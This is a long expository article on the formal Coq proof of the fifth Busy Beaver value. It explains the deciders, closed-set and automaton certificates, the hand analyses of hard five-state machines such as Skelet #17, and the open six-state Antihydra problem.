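| E | 1LA | 0LE |

The loop decider works from a transcript, which lists the state and the symbol under the head at every step. After 13 opening steps, this machine goes through a round of eight steps and then repeats it two cells further right. The table follows the head through both rounds, numbering the cells from 0, where the run started:

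| State and symbol | Cell in the first round | Cell in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | 1 | 3 |
| E0 | 0 | 2 |
| A0 | −1 | 1 |
| B1 | 0 | 2 |
| C1 | −1 | 1 |
| C1 | 0 | 2 |
| C1 | 1 | 3 |
| C0 | 2 | 4 |

This machine erases everything it writes, so both rounds begin in state D on a blank tape. It therefore repeats the round from cell 5, then from cell 7, and so on. It never reads a 1 in state A, so it never halts.

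Most travelling loops leave symbols behind them, but the transcript is still enough to identify them. The decider requires the head to begin both repetitions on the furthest cell it has reached, on the same side of the tape. Whenever the head later arrives at a cell, either it visited that cell during the last round or it has never been there. If it visited the cell, it reads the symbol it left, which matches the one it left at the corresponding point one round earlier. If it has never been there, it reads a 0, as it did one round earlier. In both cases it reads the same symbol as before, so the next round is the same too.

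This test works only if the loop begins soon enough for a simulation to reach it. One five-state machine starts to loop after more than 10^51 steps, so it needed an individual proof.

### The closed set argument

Many machines never halt and never loop. To deal with them, the proof uses what the literature calls a Closed Tape Language, and what we can call a closed set argument. A configuration is a state, a head position and the contents of the tape. Suppose that a set C of configurations meets three conditions:

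1. C contains the starting configuration, which is state A on a blank tape.
2. If c is in C, and the machine goes from c to c′ in one step, then c′ is in C.
3. C contains no configuration in which the machine halts.

Then the machine never halts. It starts inside C, each step keeps it inside C, and it cannot halt anywhere in C.

Every machine that never halts has at least one such set, consisting of the configurations it visits. But this set is usually no help, because we would have to follow the run forever to know what is in it. Instead, we look for a larger set that is easier to describe. BusyBeaverWiki's *Closed Tape Language* describes this as sorting the infinitely many possible configurations into finitely many classes and showing that each class leads only to classes on the list. If the set is so large that it includes a halting configuration, we can't tell from it whether the machine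 halts.

All the deciders except the loop decider use this argument. A loop also fits it in principle, but Blanchard and colleagues say the framework isn't useful there, since the repetition is already a proof.

### A closed set with eleven members

The n-gram decider is a good example, because it is simple and settled six million machines. Consider this machine:

| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
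|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LA |
| B | 1LC | 1RB |
| C | (halt) | 1LA |

The machine runs back and forth over a block of 1s and adds a 1 at each end. Each sweep is longer than the one before, so the machine never settles into a loop. It would halt if it ever read a 0 in state C. It has three states, but it is also on the five-state list, where it represents the 21^5 (about four million) machines made by filling in the five entries it never uses.

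An n-gram is a string of n neighbouring symbols. The decider keeps track of the state, the symbol under the head and the n symbols on each side of it, and ignores the rest of the tape. For n = 1, 1[B0]0 means that the machine is in state B reading 0, with a 1 on its left and a 0 on its right.

The run begins at 0[A0]0. The machine writes a 1, moves right and enters state B, which gives 1[B0]?. The question mark is a cell that was out of view. The decider tries every symbol that has gone out of view on that side so far, and the 0 of the blank tape. Only 0 is possible at this point, which gives 1[B0]0. The machine next writes a 1 and moves left, which gives 0[C1]1. It moves left again, to 0[A0]1, and a 1 goes out of view on the right. From now on, a hidden cell on the right may contain 0 or 1, so the next step has two possible results, 1[B1]0 and 1[B1]1, and the decider has to follow both.

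When a new symbol goes out of view, the decider also goes back over the configurations it has already found, since they may now have more successors. It stops when nothing new turns up. For this machine, it ends with 11 local configurations:

| Local configuration | Possible next configurations |
|---|---|
| 0[A0]0 | 1[B0]0, 1[B0]1 |
| 0[A0]1 and 1[A0]1 | 1[B1]0, 1[B1]1 |
| 0[A1]1 | 0[A0]1, 1[A0]1 |
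| 1[A1]1 | 0[A1]1, 1[A1]1 |
| 1[B0]0 and 1[B0]1 | 0[C1]1, 1[C1]1 |
| 1[B1]0 | 1[B0]0, 1[B0]1 |
| 1[B1]1 | 1[B1]0, 1[B1]1 |
| 0[C1]1 | 0[A0]1, 1[A0]1 |
| 1[C1]1 | 0[A1]1, 1[A1]1 |

Every entry in the right-hand column also appears in the left-hand one, so no step leads out of the list. State C occurs only with a 1 under the head, because the machine enters it by moving left from state B, and state B always has a 1 on its left. Let the set C contain every configuration that matches one of these 11 near the head, whatever is on the hidden cells. This set meets the three conditions, so the machine never halts.

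Two of the 11, 1[B0]1 and 1[A0]1, never occur in the real run. The first would require a 1 beyond the right-hand end of the block, and the second would require one beyond the left-hand end. The decider includes them because it records which symbols have gone out of view but not where they are. This makes the set larger than necessary, but it still contains no halting configuration.

The n-gram method settled 3,291,498 five-state machines, more than half of its total, using only one cell on each side of the head. For others, the decider uses two or three cells on each side. If that fails, it can also store in each tape cell the last few state–symbol pairs from the head's visits to that cell. This doesn't change the machine's behavior, but it lets the decider distinguish 1s written in different circumstances. This version settled 887,093 machines. A variant that keeps each distinct pair once,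 with the most recent first, settled 182 more.

### Repeated words and finite automata

Repeated word lists also describe a closed set, but with patterns that cover the whole tape. The decider cuts the tape into blocks of equal length and groups identical neighbouring blocks. With blocks of two symbols, it might describe the tape to the right of the head as two copies of 11, three of 01 and four of 11, followed by 0s. It then replaces any count at or above a chosen threshold, such as three, with "three or more".

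When the head reaches a group of three or more identical blocks, the decider removes one block and considers two cases, one where exactly two blocks remain and one where three or more do. If this eventually produces no new patterns, and none of the patterns leads to a halt, the patterns describe a closed set. The proof needs 845 patterns for an average machine of this type and 143,181 for the worst one.

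Both methods produce sets of configurations that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton reads a word one symbol at a time, moves among a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the word at the end. We can turn a configuration into a word by writing out the tape and inserting the machine's state just before the symbol under the head, as in 110B01. *Thoughts on Closed Position Set*, a post on the project's forum, connects an earlier relative of the n-gram method to finite automata by using a regular grammar to describe what the method allows on each side of the head.

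One can also search for a suitable automaton directly, without first choosing a particular kind of pattern. The proof does this for 23 machines, using automata that reject the configurations in the closed set instead of accepting them. Each automaton accepts every configuration from which the machine would eventually halt, and perhaps some others, but rejects the starting configuration. No step leads from a rejected configuration to an accepted one, so the machine never halts.

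### Regular and irregular machines

No finite automaton accepts exactly those words that consist of some number of 0s followed by equally many 1s. It would need a different state for each possible number of 0s, and it has only finitely many states. So if a Turing machine avoids halting only because two growing numbers on its tape stay equal, it may be impossible to describe why with a finite automaton.

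A weighted automaton gets around this by keeping a running total. For example, it can add 1 for each 0, subtract 1 for each 1, and require a final total of zero. In the proof, one weighted automaton reads the tape to the left of the head, another reads the tape to the right, and the certificate limits their combined total. These limits exclude configurations that an ordinary automaton would have to allow, including the ones that lead to a halt. Weighted automata settled 17 machines. Most needed fewer than ten internal states on each side, but a few needed about 50, and people built those automata by hand.

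Blanchard and colleagues call a non-halting machine regular if some closed set that a finite automaton can recognise proves that it never halts, and irregular otherwise. All 609,216 non-halting machines on the four-state list are regular. Loops and n-gram sets prove that all but two of them never halt, and repeated word lists prove it for the other two.

The five-state list appears to be different. Blanchard and colleagues strongly suspect that the 17 machines are irregular, because an intensive search found no ordinary automaton for any of them. The search is reasonable evidence but not a proof, since a suitable automaton could be larger than any tried so far. Contributors have also given informal arguments that two of the 13 machines with individual proofs are irregular.

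If they are right, going from four states to five added a new kind of difficulty as well as more machines. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(5)*, the five-state machines are the only class with irregular machines but no Cryptids, which are machines whose halting question looks like a hard open problem in mathematics. Blanchard and colleagues call the absence of five-state Cryptids surprising and lucky. If there had been one, better deciders alone would probably not have been enough to classify it.

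### The last few machines

The 183 machines in the long-simulation row all halt, but not within 4,100 steps, so the proof runs them for up to 47,176,870 steps. This limit is the conjectured answer, but the proof doesn't assume that the conjecture is true. If some machine had halted later, the simulation would not have reached its halt and every attempt to show that it never halts would have failed, so the proof could not have been completed. The runner-up halts after 23,554,764 steps, about half as many as the champion.

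Another 24 machines start by writing 0s, which leaves the tape blank, and are otherwise copies of machines that the proof deals with elsewhere. Renaming the state in which such a machine first writes a 1 as state A gives a machine that visits the same configurations apart from the first few, so the proof for the renamed machine also works for the original. For 23 of the 24, that proof uses an ordinary or weighted automaton, and for the other it is one of the 13 individual proofs.

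### Searching for a certificate and checking it

Finding a closed set can be much harder than checking one. Some of the 23 finite automata took several weeks to find, essentially by brute force. *Closed Tape Languages*, another forum post, describes how to reduce the work by searching only for the part of the automaton that reads one side of the tape. A known algorithm can then work out the rest. Even so, the number of candidates soon becomes too large to search.

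Checking an automaton takes a modest, predictable amount of work. We can write the automaton as a few small matrices of 0s and 1s, which show how each symbol moves it from one state to another. The checker multiplies these matrices and compares the results to test a condition for each entry in the Turing machine's table, plus a few more for the starting configuration and the ends of the tape. If all the conditions hold, the Turing machine never halts.

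mxdys therefore stored 40 of these automata in the proof as certificates, 23 ordinary and 17 weighted, and Coq checks them instead of searching for them. For the 6,577 machines that need repeated word lists, the proof stores a block length and a threshold, which a separate C++ program found by trying many combinations. Coq then builds the list of patterns itself.

With this division of labour, nobody has to trust the search programs. A buggy program may miss a certificate or produce a bad one, but a bad certificate will fail the check. It also doesn't matter whether a certificate came from a program or a person.

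### What one has to trust

Earlier proofs required much more trust. Brady published the value of S(4) in 1983 after examining the last machines by reading long printouts of their runs. He wrote that he had "determined to the author's satisfaction" that they would never stop. In 2003, Georgi Georgiev released a program that left only 43 five-state machines unsolved, but it was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal, and others found its results hard to confirm.

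Coq-BB5 removes most of these doubts. For each decider, mxdys wrote a version in Coq's own programming language and proved a general theorem about it. As Stérin explains in *Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, the theorem must establish that whenever the decider returns HALT or NONHALT, the answer is true. A correct decider may still return UNKNOWN often. Another theorem shows that it is enough to consider the machines in tree normal form. Coq then enumerates these machines, runs the deciders on them, and uses the answers as steps in the proof.

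The proof at first took about 13 hours on a laptop, although most people in the project had thought that the enumeration would be too slow to run inside a proof assistant. Running parts of the tree in parallel on 13 processor cores cut the time to three hours, and a faster way of running programs in Coq cut it to about 45 minutes. According to mxdys, the proof needs about 4 GB of memory.

The proof consists of 27,274 lines of Coq and 638 lemmas, along with 10,553 lines and 319 lemmas from an earlier library that covers most of the individual proofs. Readers can rely on the result without reading all this. The definitions and the main theorem are in a separate, commented file of 121 lines that is readable without expertise in Coq. If its definitions describe Turing machines and halting correctly, the theorem means what it appears to mean.

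The proof also assumes one standard mathematical axiom, that two functions are equal if they give the same value at every point. Blanchard and colleagues note that the proof could avoid this axiom but would then be more complicated.

Finally, one has to trust Coq itself, since a bug in it could let a false proof through. According to the review page for mxdys's *Coq-BB5* (2024), two Coq experts, Yannick Forster and Théo Zimmermann, examined the proof and agreed that the formal theorem corresponds to the claim about S(5) and that the proof uses only the one axiom. Experts also checked that the proof does not exploit a bug in Coq.

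Some related numbers have slightly weaker support. The largest number of 1s that a halting five-state machine can leave on its tape is 4,098, and the largest number of cells it can visit is 12,289. Blanchard and colleagues calculated these figures from the list of machines that the proof produced, rather than proving them inside Coq. For the number of 1s, they asked for three independent calculations, which agreed.

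### What the classification leaves open

Anyone can now find out whether a five-state machine halts from a blank tape. They rename its states in the order it visits them, swap left and right if its first move is left, remove the table entries it never uses, and look up the resulting table in the published list.

The list does not provide the same information about other starting tapes. A closed set sometimes helps, because a machine cannot halt from any configuration in the set. The sweeping machine above, for example, cannot halt from any of the infinitely many tapes that match one of the 11 local configurations near the head. But nobody knows whether some five-state machine is universal. The proof that S(5) = 47,176,870 does not help much with this question because it covers only one input.

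The classification also doesn't explain how every machine works. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, which it settles with a method that Coq-BB5 does not use. A picture of the machine's first 10,000 steps looks extremely complicated. The machine can halt only by reading a 0 in state C. It can enter C only by moving left from state B, and B only by moving right from state A. The move from A to B leaves a 1 behind, and the move from B to C returns the machine to that same cell, so it always reads a 1 in state C. This proves that the machine never halts, but it explains almost nothing about the complicated pattern.

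Closed sets can be just as uninformative. The last version of the n-gram decider proves that a machine whose run looks like a fractal never halts, which neither of the simpler versions is known to do. The proof is a long list of local configurations and does not describe how the fractal arises.

The deciders could ignore anything about a machine that didn't affect whether it halts. Researchers who want to describe a network's mechanism can ignore much less, so the figure of 181 million is a poor guide to how many small programs people can explain that fully.

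Blanchard and colleagues sort many of the machines into families by how their runs look. Bouncers move back and forth over a growing pattern, and counters write out successive numbers in base 2, 3 or 3/2, or with Fibonacci numbers. They leave open the problem of completely classifying the five-state counters. They warn against taking the families too seriously, because machines that look alike can work in very different ways. The family they call bells includes both the five-state champion, which halts, and Antihydra, whose halting nobody has been able to prove or disprove.

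## Hand analysis of the champion and the thirteen hardest five-state machines

In November 1990, nine months after Marxen and Buntrock published the Marxen–Buntrock champion, Michael Buro worked out by hand why it halts, which a picture of its run doesn't show. Pascal Michel did the same independently in 1993. Michel's *Behavior of busy beavers* (2004) reduces the whole run to a rule about a single number. The rule determines whether the machine halts, gives the exact number of steps, and describes the mechanism, so it is a full explanation in all three senses.

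### A rule about one number

Let C(n) be the configuration in which the head is on a 0 in state A, with a block of n 1s immediately to its right and 0s everywhere else. The blank tape is C(0). What happens next depends on the remainder when we divide n by 3:

| Block length n | Result | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3k | C(5k + 6) | 5k² + 19k + 15 |
| 3k + 1 | C(5k + 9) | 5k² + 25k + 27 |
| 3k + 2 | Halts | 6k + 12 |

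BusyBeaverWiki's *5-state busy beaver winner* derives this from the machine's table using shift rules, each of which replaces a long series of identical moves with a single formula. From C(n), the machine writes a 1, crosses the block in state B, adds three ones at the far end, and turns back in state A. There are now n + 3 ones under the head or to its left. As the head moves left, the machine cycles through states A, C and E, changing each 111 to 001.

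If n = 3k, the 1s divide evenly into k + 1 groups, and the machine reaches the blank cell beyond them in state A. If n = 3k + 1, one 1 is left over. The machine expands it into a block of three and then reaches a blank cell in state A. If n = 3k + 2, two 1s are left over, and the machine reaches the blank cell in state E, where it halts.

In the first two cases, the machine then goes back and forth to fill in the 0s. Each round trip turns the nearest 001 into 111 and adds two 1s on the left, so the solid block grows by five. After k + 1 round trips, the block also joins a single 1 at the far right. Its length is then 5(k + 1) + 1 = 5k + 6, or 5k + 9 if there was a 1 left over, so the machine has turned every three 1s into about five.

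Starting from the blank tape, the machine applies the rule 15 times:

| n | Remainder | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 6 | 0 | 73 |
| 16 | 1 | 277 |
| 34 | 1 | 907 |
| 64 | 1 | 2,757 |
| 114 | 0 | 7,957 |
| 196 | 1 | 22,777 |
| 334 | 1 | 64,407 |
| 564 | 0 | 180,307 |
| 946 | 1 | 504,027 |
| 1,584 | 0 | 1,403,967 |
| 2,646 | 0 | 3,906,393 |
| 4,416 | 0 | 10,861,903 |
| 7,366 | 1 | 30,196,527 |
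| 12,284 | 2 | 24,576 |

The steps add up to 47,176,870, and the second-to-last application accounts for almost two-thirds of them. At the end, the tape holds 4,095 copies of 001 and a few other ones, for a total of 4,098 ones if the halting step writes a 1, as it does in Michel's version of the table.

The rule also covers inputs that the five-state classification does not. From C(2), for example, the machine halts in 12 steps.

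The machine halts the first time the remainder is 2, and we find out when that happens by doing the arithmetic. There is no deeper reason why the run lasts so long. If the remainders were random, a run starting from 0 would have about a 1 in 195 chance of reaching a fifteenth application. But this machine won a competition among millions, so we should expect some luck of this kind. The runner-up has a very similar rule, in which 3k goes to 5k + 3, 3k + 2 goes to 5k + 7, and 3k + 1 halts. It also lasts 15 applications, but its numbers are smaller.

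This analysis depends heavily on repetition. The champion keeps returning to the same kind of configuration, and in between it repeats a few short routines thousands of times, so a handful of formulas can replace millions of steps. Michel doesn't discuss neural networks, but a network that runs for ten steps has much less repetition to exploit. Its short running time makes it easy to simulate, but may also remove the main shortcut that worked here.

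### Thirteen machines that needed their own proofs

The 13 sporadic machines never halt, but none of the deciders in the Coq proof could show this. Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, had picked out all 13 by 2003. Eight, with names such as Skelet #17, were among the 43 machines his program left unsolved. He had marked the other five as "easily provable by hand". *Historical survey of Busy Beavers* (Michel, 2004) reports that Daniel Briggs, who began analysing Georgiev's machines by hand in 2010, wrote in 2021 that only ten machines were truly difficult.

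The Busy Beaver Challenge's website draws a space-time diagram for any machine, with one row for each step and black and white squares for the 0s and 1s on the tape. An analyst can use these pictures to guess which stretches of tape to treat as units, such as a block of 1s or the digits of a number. The analyst then looks for rules that take one convenient configuration to the next, as with C(n) for the champion. To prove that a machine never halts, the analyst also needs an invariant, a property that every application of the rules preserves and that makes halting impossible. Finally, someone has to turn the argument into a proof that Coq accepts.

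Blanchard and colleagues credit different people with the analysis and the formal proof in most cases:

| Machines | Analysis | Coq proof |
|---|---|---|
| Five Finned Machines | Justin Blanchard | Maja Kądziołka |
| Five Shift Overflow Counters | Shawn Ligocki | Jason Yuen and Kądziołka |
| Skelet #1 | Pavel Kropitz and Ligocki | Kądziołka |
| Skelet #10 | Briggs and Ligocki, independently | Kądziołka |
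| Skelet #17 | savask and Chris Xu | mxdys |

The Finned Machines are the five that Georgiev thought would be easy. Each keeps three numbers on its tape in unary, representing a number n as n copies of the same pattern. The machine changes the three numbers but preserves a linear relation between them, such as a = b + 2c, and this relation is the invariant. The machine's moves also test the relation, and it would halt if the relation ever failed.

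Ordinary finite automata are poorly suited to proving that these five machines never halt, and the contributor Iijil has argued that none can do so for Finned #3. Blanchard instead built certificates by hand, which resemble the weighted automata used for 17 other machines. A later extension of the repeated-word method reportedly settles all five automatically. A machine can therefore be classed as sporadic just because nobody had written the right decider by 2024.

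The Shift Overflow Counters (Skelet #15, #26, #33, #34 and #35) each keep two binary counters, one at each end of the tape. Most of the time, the machine adds 1 to each. A counter overflows when all its digits are 1s and it needs another digit, as when 111 becomes 1000. The overflow starts a more complicated reset phase, and the machine would halt if the counter overflowed again before that phase ended.

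Proving that this never happens requires a property of the counters that holds throughout the reset and rules out a second overflow. Ligocki described the machines in February 2023, with an informal proof for Skelet #34 and conjectures about the other four. Yuen and Kądziołka then proved all five cases in Coq, with a separate file of proofs for each machine, although the machines are similar enough to share a description.

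### A loop that begins after 10^51 steps

Skelet #1 has no invariant of this kind. It eventually enters a travelling loop, as most machines on the five-state list do. But one round takes 8,468,569,863 steps, about 180 times as long as the champion's entire run, and the first round doesn't begin until about step 5.42 × 10^51. At a trillion steps a second, a direct simulation would take more than 10^32 years to reach that step.

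Kropitz and Ligocki reached the loop by accelerated simulation, in which a program recognises a predictable stretch and jumps to the end of it. One application of the champion's rule does the same thing, and can skip 30 million steps. Ligocki and Kropitz (2023), in *Skelet #1 is infinite ... we think*, announced the result in March with the caution that the title suggests. In August, mei (2023), in *Skelet #1 is a translated cycler*, reported that Coq agreed. (mei is Kądziołka's online name.)

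A contributor named Huang later calculated approximately when the loop starts, although BusyBeaverWiki's *Skelet 1* still lists the exact step as an unsolved problem. Blanchard and colleagues describe everything before the loop as chaos. We know that this machine never halts and what it does in the long run, but we have no short account of its first 10^51 steps.

### Two counters in step

Skelet #10 is much easier to describe. It counts up using Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, where each is the sum of the previous two). Every positive whole number can be written in exactly one way as a sum of different Fibonacci numbers with no two next to each other in the sequence. For example, 17 = 13 + 3 + 1. If we write 1 for each Fibonacci number we use and 0 for each one we don't, starting with the largest, 17 is 100101. Adding 1 gives 18 = 13 + 5, or 101000.

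The machine keeps one such counter at each end of the tape. BusyBeaverWiki's *Skelet 10* sets out the rules for the right-hand counter beside the rules for adding 1 in this number system, and the two sets match symbol for symbol. The left-hand counter is harder to recognise, because the machine writes each 0 as 00 and each 10 as 1010, reverses the order, and leaves off the last two symbols.

The head leaves the left-hand counter in state B if the right-hand counter currently ends in 1, and in state A if that counter ends in 0. These are the states it needs to add 1 correctly on the right. This works because both counters hold matching numbers, so the update on the left determines the last digit on the right. The machine would halt if the numbers ever stopped matching, but they always match because each round adds 1 to both.

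Skelet #10 is hard because the proof has to compare digits at opposite ends of a growing tape. The Fibonacci number system isn't the obstacle, since the n-gram decider can decide some machines that keep a single Fibonacci counter. For typical machines with two synchronised counters, BusyBeaverWiki's *Sync bi-counter* describes folding the tape in the middle so that one counter lies on top of the other. A closed set argument then usually works, presumably because matching digits are now next to each other.

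Briggs and Ligocki had to supply the idea of using Fibonacci numbers, which appear nowhere in the ten-entry table. Once they had the right variables, the behaviour became simple. Explaining some trained networks may likewise depend on finding quantities that no single neuron represents, though none of these analysts draws that conclusion.

### Skelet #17 and Gray code

Skelet #17 was the last five-state machine to be settled. Xu (2024) remarks in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* that every known attempt to classify it had failed, and that contributors generally considered it and Skelet #1 the two hardest machines.

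The first useful step came from savask, who described the tape as a list of whole numbers. The machine writes each number n as n copies of 10 and separates the numbers with single 1s. savask also noticed a connection with Gray code, a way of writing numbers in 0s and 1s so that consecutive numbers differ in only one digit. To see the connection, we write 0 for each even number in the list and 1 for each odd one, ignoring the last number. BusyBeaverWiki's *Skelet 17* tabulates the early lists, including these five in a row:

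| List | Even or odd | Value in Gray code |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 | 0010 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0110 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 1, 3, 2 | 0111 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 1 | 0101 | 6 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 0 | 0100 | 7 |

To get from one list to the next, we find the rightmost odd number, add 1 to the number on its left, and subtract 1 from the last number. In 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, the rightmost odd number is the 1, so the 0 before it becomes 1 and the 4 becomes 3. The last number works as a timer, and the value in Gray code goes up by 1 at each update.

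When the timer runs out, other rules apply. They can lengthen or shorten the list and can reverse the direction of the count. The list after the last one in the table is 1, 1, 2, 4, which has the value 4, and the machine then counts down to 0.

The machine could halt during one of these countdowns. It halts if the first two numbers in the list are both 0 and all the others are even. This countdown ends at 2, 2, 4, 0, where every number is even but the first two are not 0, so the machine continues. The proof has to show that no countdown ever meets the halting condition.

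Xu does this with lists of powers of 2. The list 0, 2, 4, 0 leads to 0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 0, and in general a list of this form that ends in 2^(2k), 0 leads to one that ends in 2^(2k+2), 0. The machine therefore passes through infinitely many of these lists and never halts. It reaches the first three after 14, 251 and 4,088 updates, so each takes about 16 times as long to reach as the one before.

To make the rules manageable, Xu split some updates into two steps with an imaginary list between them. Some of these lists contain −1, but the tape cannot hold −1 copies of 10. Like the Fibonacci numbers in Skelet #10, these imaginary steps are part of the explanation and do not correspond to anything observable on the tape.

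Yuan and Blanchard (2024) argue in *Skelet #17 is irregular* that no finite automaton could have replaced this proof. If we interrupt a run and make the last number in the list much larger, while keeping it even, the count has time to reach 0 before it changes direction, and the machine eventually halts. But the last number also grows without limit in the real run. We can therefore pick an infinite series of lists from that run, each with a last number large enough to make any earlier list in the series halt if we swapped it in.

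Suppose an automaton reaches the last number of two of these lists in the same state. It must then give the same result for a configuration the machine visits and for a swapped one that leads to a halt. No closed set can contain both. The automaton therefore needs a different state for each list in the series, but it has only finitely many.

mxdys finished a Coq proof for Skelet #17 in May 2024. It builds on Xu's work but uses a different argument, and with it mxdys completed the five-state classification.

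### Short programs with long proofs

The Coq proof for Skelet #17 is almost 7,000 lines long, while the machine's table takes about 44 bits to specify. Even at ten characters a line, the proof would be more than 10,000 times as long as the table. The Coq proofs for the other 12 sporadic machines, together with the library they use, total at most about one and a half times the length of the Skelet #17 proof.

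A formal proof has to spell out every step, so its length exaggerates how much a person needs to read. Xu's version for human readers is ten pages. The champion's table is as long as Skelet #17's, but a few paragraphs are enough to derive the champion's rule, so we can infer very little from a program's length about the length of its shortest known explanation.

If this carries over to networks, having few parameters doesn't guarantee a short explanation. But it would be a mistake to apply the ratio of 10,000 to networks, because their explanations don't have to be exact.

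### Families and hybrids

Recognising a machine's family from its diagram and reusing an earlier analysis would save a lot of work. This works for bouncers. Contributors have defined them formally and written efficient deciders for them, although the final Coq proof uses other methods.

Most of the other families in Blanchard and colleagues' survey are much more loosely defined. A helix is a machine whose diagram resembles a double helix, and a fractal is one whose diagram keeps producing similar patterns as one zooms out. These labels describe only the outline of the diagram, which can leave out much of how a machine works. Among the counters, for example, one machine has a base-2 counter on the left of the tape and a base-3 counter on the right, while Skelet #10 uses two different encodings of the same number system.

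The families also overlap. Some machines are part bouncer and part counter, and one draws a fractal triangle that grows from the side of a bouncer. Others fit no family, and contributors have given them names like "fountain" and "toboggan". Blanchard and colleagues expect machines with more states to include more hybrids and variations, so that sorting them this way soon becomes futile.

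## Six-state machines whose rules are known but whose halting is not

Some six-state machines follow rules as short and exact as the five-state champion's, yet nobody can prove whether they halt. mxdys noticed the erratic behaviour of the best-known one, Antihydra, in June 2024, a few weeks after finishing the five-state proof, and another contributor, Racheline, soon found the rules behind it. In October 2026 *At the Limits of Computability*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, still described whether Antihydra halts as unknown, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* lists it as an unsolved problem.

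### From twelve table entries to three rules

| State | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 0 | 1RB | 0LC | 1LD | 1LA | 1LF | (halt) |
| Reading 1 | 1RA | 1LE | 1LC | 0LB | 1RE | 0RA |

Let A(a, b) be the configuration with a block of a 1s, then one 0, then a block of b 1s, and the head in state E on the blank cell just after the second block. From there the machine works in rounds, each of which removes two 1s from the right end of the second block and adds three 1s to a new block further right.

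The rounds stop when two or three 1s of the old block remain. If b was even, two remain, and the head runs on through the first block, which ends up two 1s longer. If b was odd, three remain, and the head reaches the right end of the first block in state F. If it reads a 1 there, the machine erases it, which shortens the first block by one. If the first block is empty, the machine reads a 0 in state F and halts.

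| Configuration | Result | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| A(a, 2k) | A(a + 2, 3k + 2) | 3k² + 12k + 2a + 11 |
| A(a, 2k + 1), with a at least 1 | A(a − 1, 3k + 3) | 3k² + 12k + 5 |
| A(0, 2k + 1) | Halts | 3k² + 9k |

So b grows by about half each time, while a works as a counter. It goes up by 2 when b is even and down by 1 when b is odd, and the machine halts if b is odd when the counter is at 0. From a blank tape, the machine reaches A(0, 4) after 11 steps and continues like this:

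| a | b | b + 4 | Odd or even | Steps to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | Even | 47 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | Even | 111 |
| 4 | 14 | 18 | Even | 250 |
| 6 | 23 | 27 | Odd | 500 |
| 5 | 36 | 40 | Even | 1,209 |
| 7 | 56 | 60 | Even | 2,713 |
| 9 | 86 | 90 | Even | 6,092 |
| 11 | 131 | 135 | Odd | 13,460 |
| 10 | 198 | 202 | Even | 30,622 |
| 12 | 299 | 303 | Odd | 68,396 |

The halting rule is easy to miss because the run from a blank tape has never used it. *At the Limits of Computability* describes an AI system that infers such rules from recorded runs, with Antihydra as the worked example. A language model first writes a program containing only the other two rules. The program agrees with the recorded run, but from A(0, 9) it would send the counter to −1. The model finds the error by simulating the machine from A(0, 9), where it halts. So a description can fit the whole observed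 run and still omit the rule that makes the machine halt.

### A question about odd and even numbers

Adding 4 to every value of b makes the rules simpler, and Blanchard and colleagues state the problem in this form. The sequence starts at x = 8, and each step replaces x by 3x/2 if it is even and by (3x − 1)/2 if it is odd. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence has included more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

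In the Collatz conjecture, too, the next number depends on whether the current one is odd or even. Michel's *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) uses "Collatz-like" for machines whose rules take numbers of the form ak + b to ck + d, with a different b and d for each remainder. The five-state champion is one of them, and we know it halts because we can follow its rule from the blank tape until it does. If a sequence never meets its halting condition, calculating more terms will never show this, so halting can be too hard to decide even for one starting value.

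Brubaker's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* gives an example without Turing machines. If we change the 3x + 1 in the Collatz procedure to 5x + 1, the sequence starting from 7 appears to grow forever, but nobody has proved that it does. Brubaker also corrects a popular claim that Antihydra encodes the Collatz conjecture. As far as anyone knows, a proof of one would not settle the other, although a technique that worked on one would be promising for the other.

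Michel's *Problems in number theory from busy beaver competition* (2013) had predicted that people trying to prove more and more machines non-halting would run into hard open problems. Conway proved in 1972 that no program can answer questions like Antihydra's for every rule in a certain class of Collatz-like rules, but his theorem doesn't show that Antihydra's own question is unanswerable.

Antihydra has a closer relative in number theory. If we subtract 1 from each x, we get 7, 11, 17, 26, 39 and so on, and for some fixed number K the nth term is K × (3/2)^n rounded down. Whether Antihydra halts therefore depends on the order in which odd and even terms appear. BusyBeaverWiki connects this to Mahler's Z-number problem, a long-standing open question about the fractional parts of multiples of (3/2)^n. A proof that the fractional parts are evenly spread could show that odd and even numbers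 are equally common in the long run. To rule out a temporary excess of odd values of x, we would also need to know how soon the balance sets in.

### Why Antihydra almost certainly runs forever

Suppose that each new x is odd or even with equal probability, independently of all the others. The counter then follows a random walk, going up by 2 or down by 1. Let P(a) be the chance that it ever drops below 0, starting from a. By considering the next move, we get

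P(a) = ½ P(a − 1) + ½ P(a + 2), with P(−1) = 1.

If we try P(a) = r^(a+1), this becomes r³ − 2r + 1 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

At the start, with a = 0, this gives a 62% chance of halting. Antihydra survived because its first few numbers were mostly even, and by a = 12 the chance falls to about 1 in 521. The counter rises by half a unit per move on average, so the chance of halting soon becomes negligible. Blanchard and colleagues calculate a probability of about 4.84 × 10^−224,394,395. A later simulation applied the rules 2^38 times, or about 275 billion, and the counter passed 2^37. According to BusyBeaverWiki, this puts the probability below about 2.9 × 10^−28,723,042,565. That Antihydra never halts is an example of what Conway called "probvious", meaning overwhelmingly likely on a probabilistic argument but not proved.

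Part of the argument can be made rigorous. Whether each of t successive numbers, starting with x, is odd or even depends only on the last t binary digits of x, and each of the 2^t possible patterns comes from exactly one choice of those digits. For t = 2, numbers ending in 00 give even then even, 01 gives odd then odd, 10 gives even then odd, and 11 gives odd then even. So if the binary digits of the starting number are random, the odd/even pattern is a sequence of independent coin flips.

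But Antihydra starts from 8, which is 1000 in binary. A random starting number supplies a fresh random digit for every flip, while 8 has only 0s to the left of its 1. Any further randomness has to come from the arithmetic, and nobody has proved that it is random enough.

### Other Cryptids

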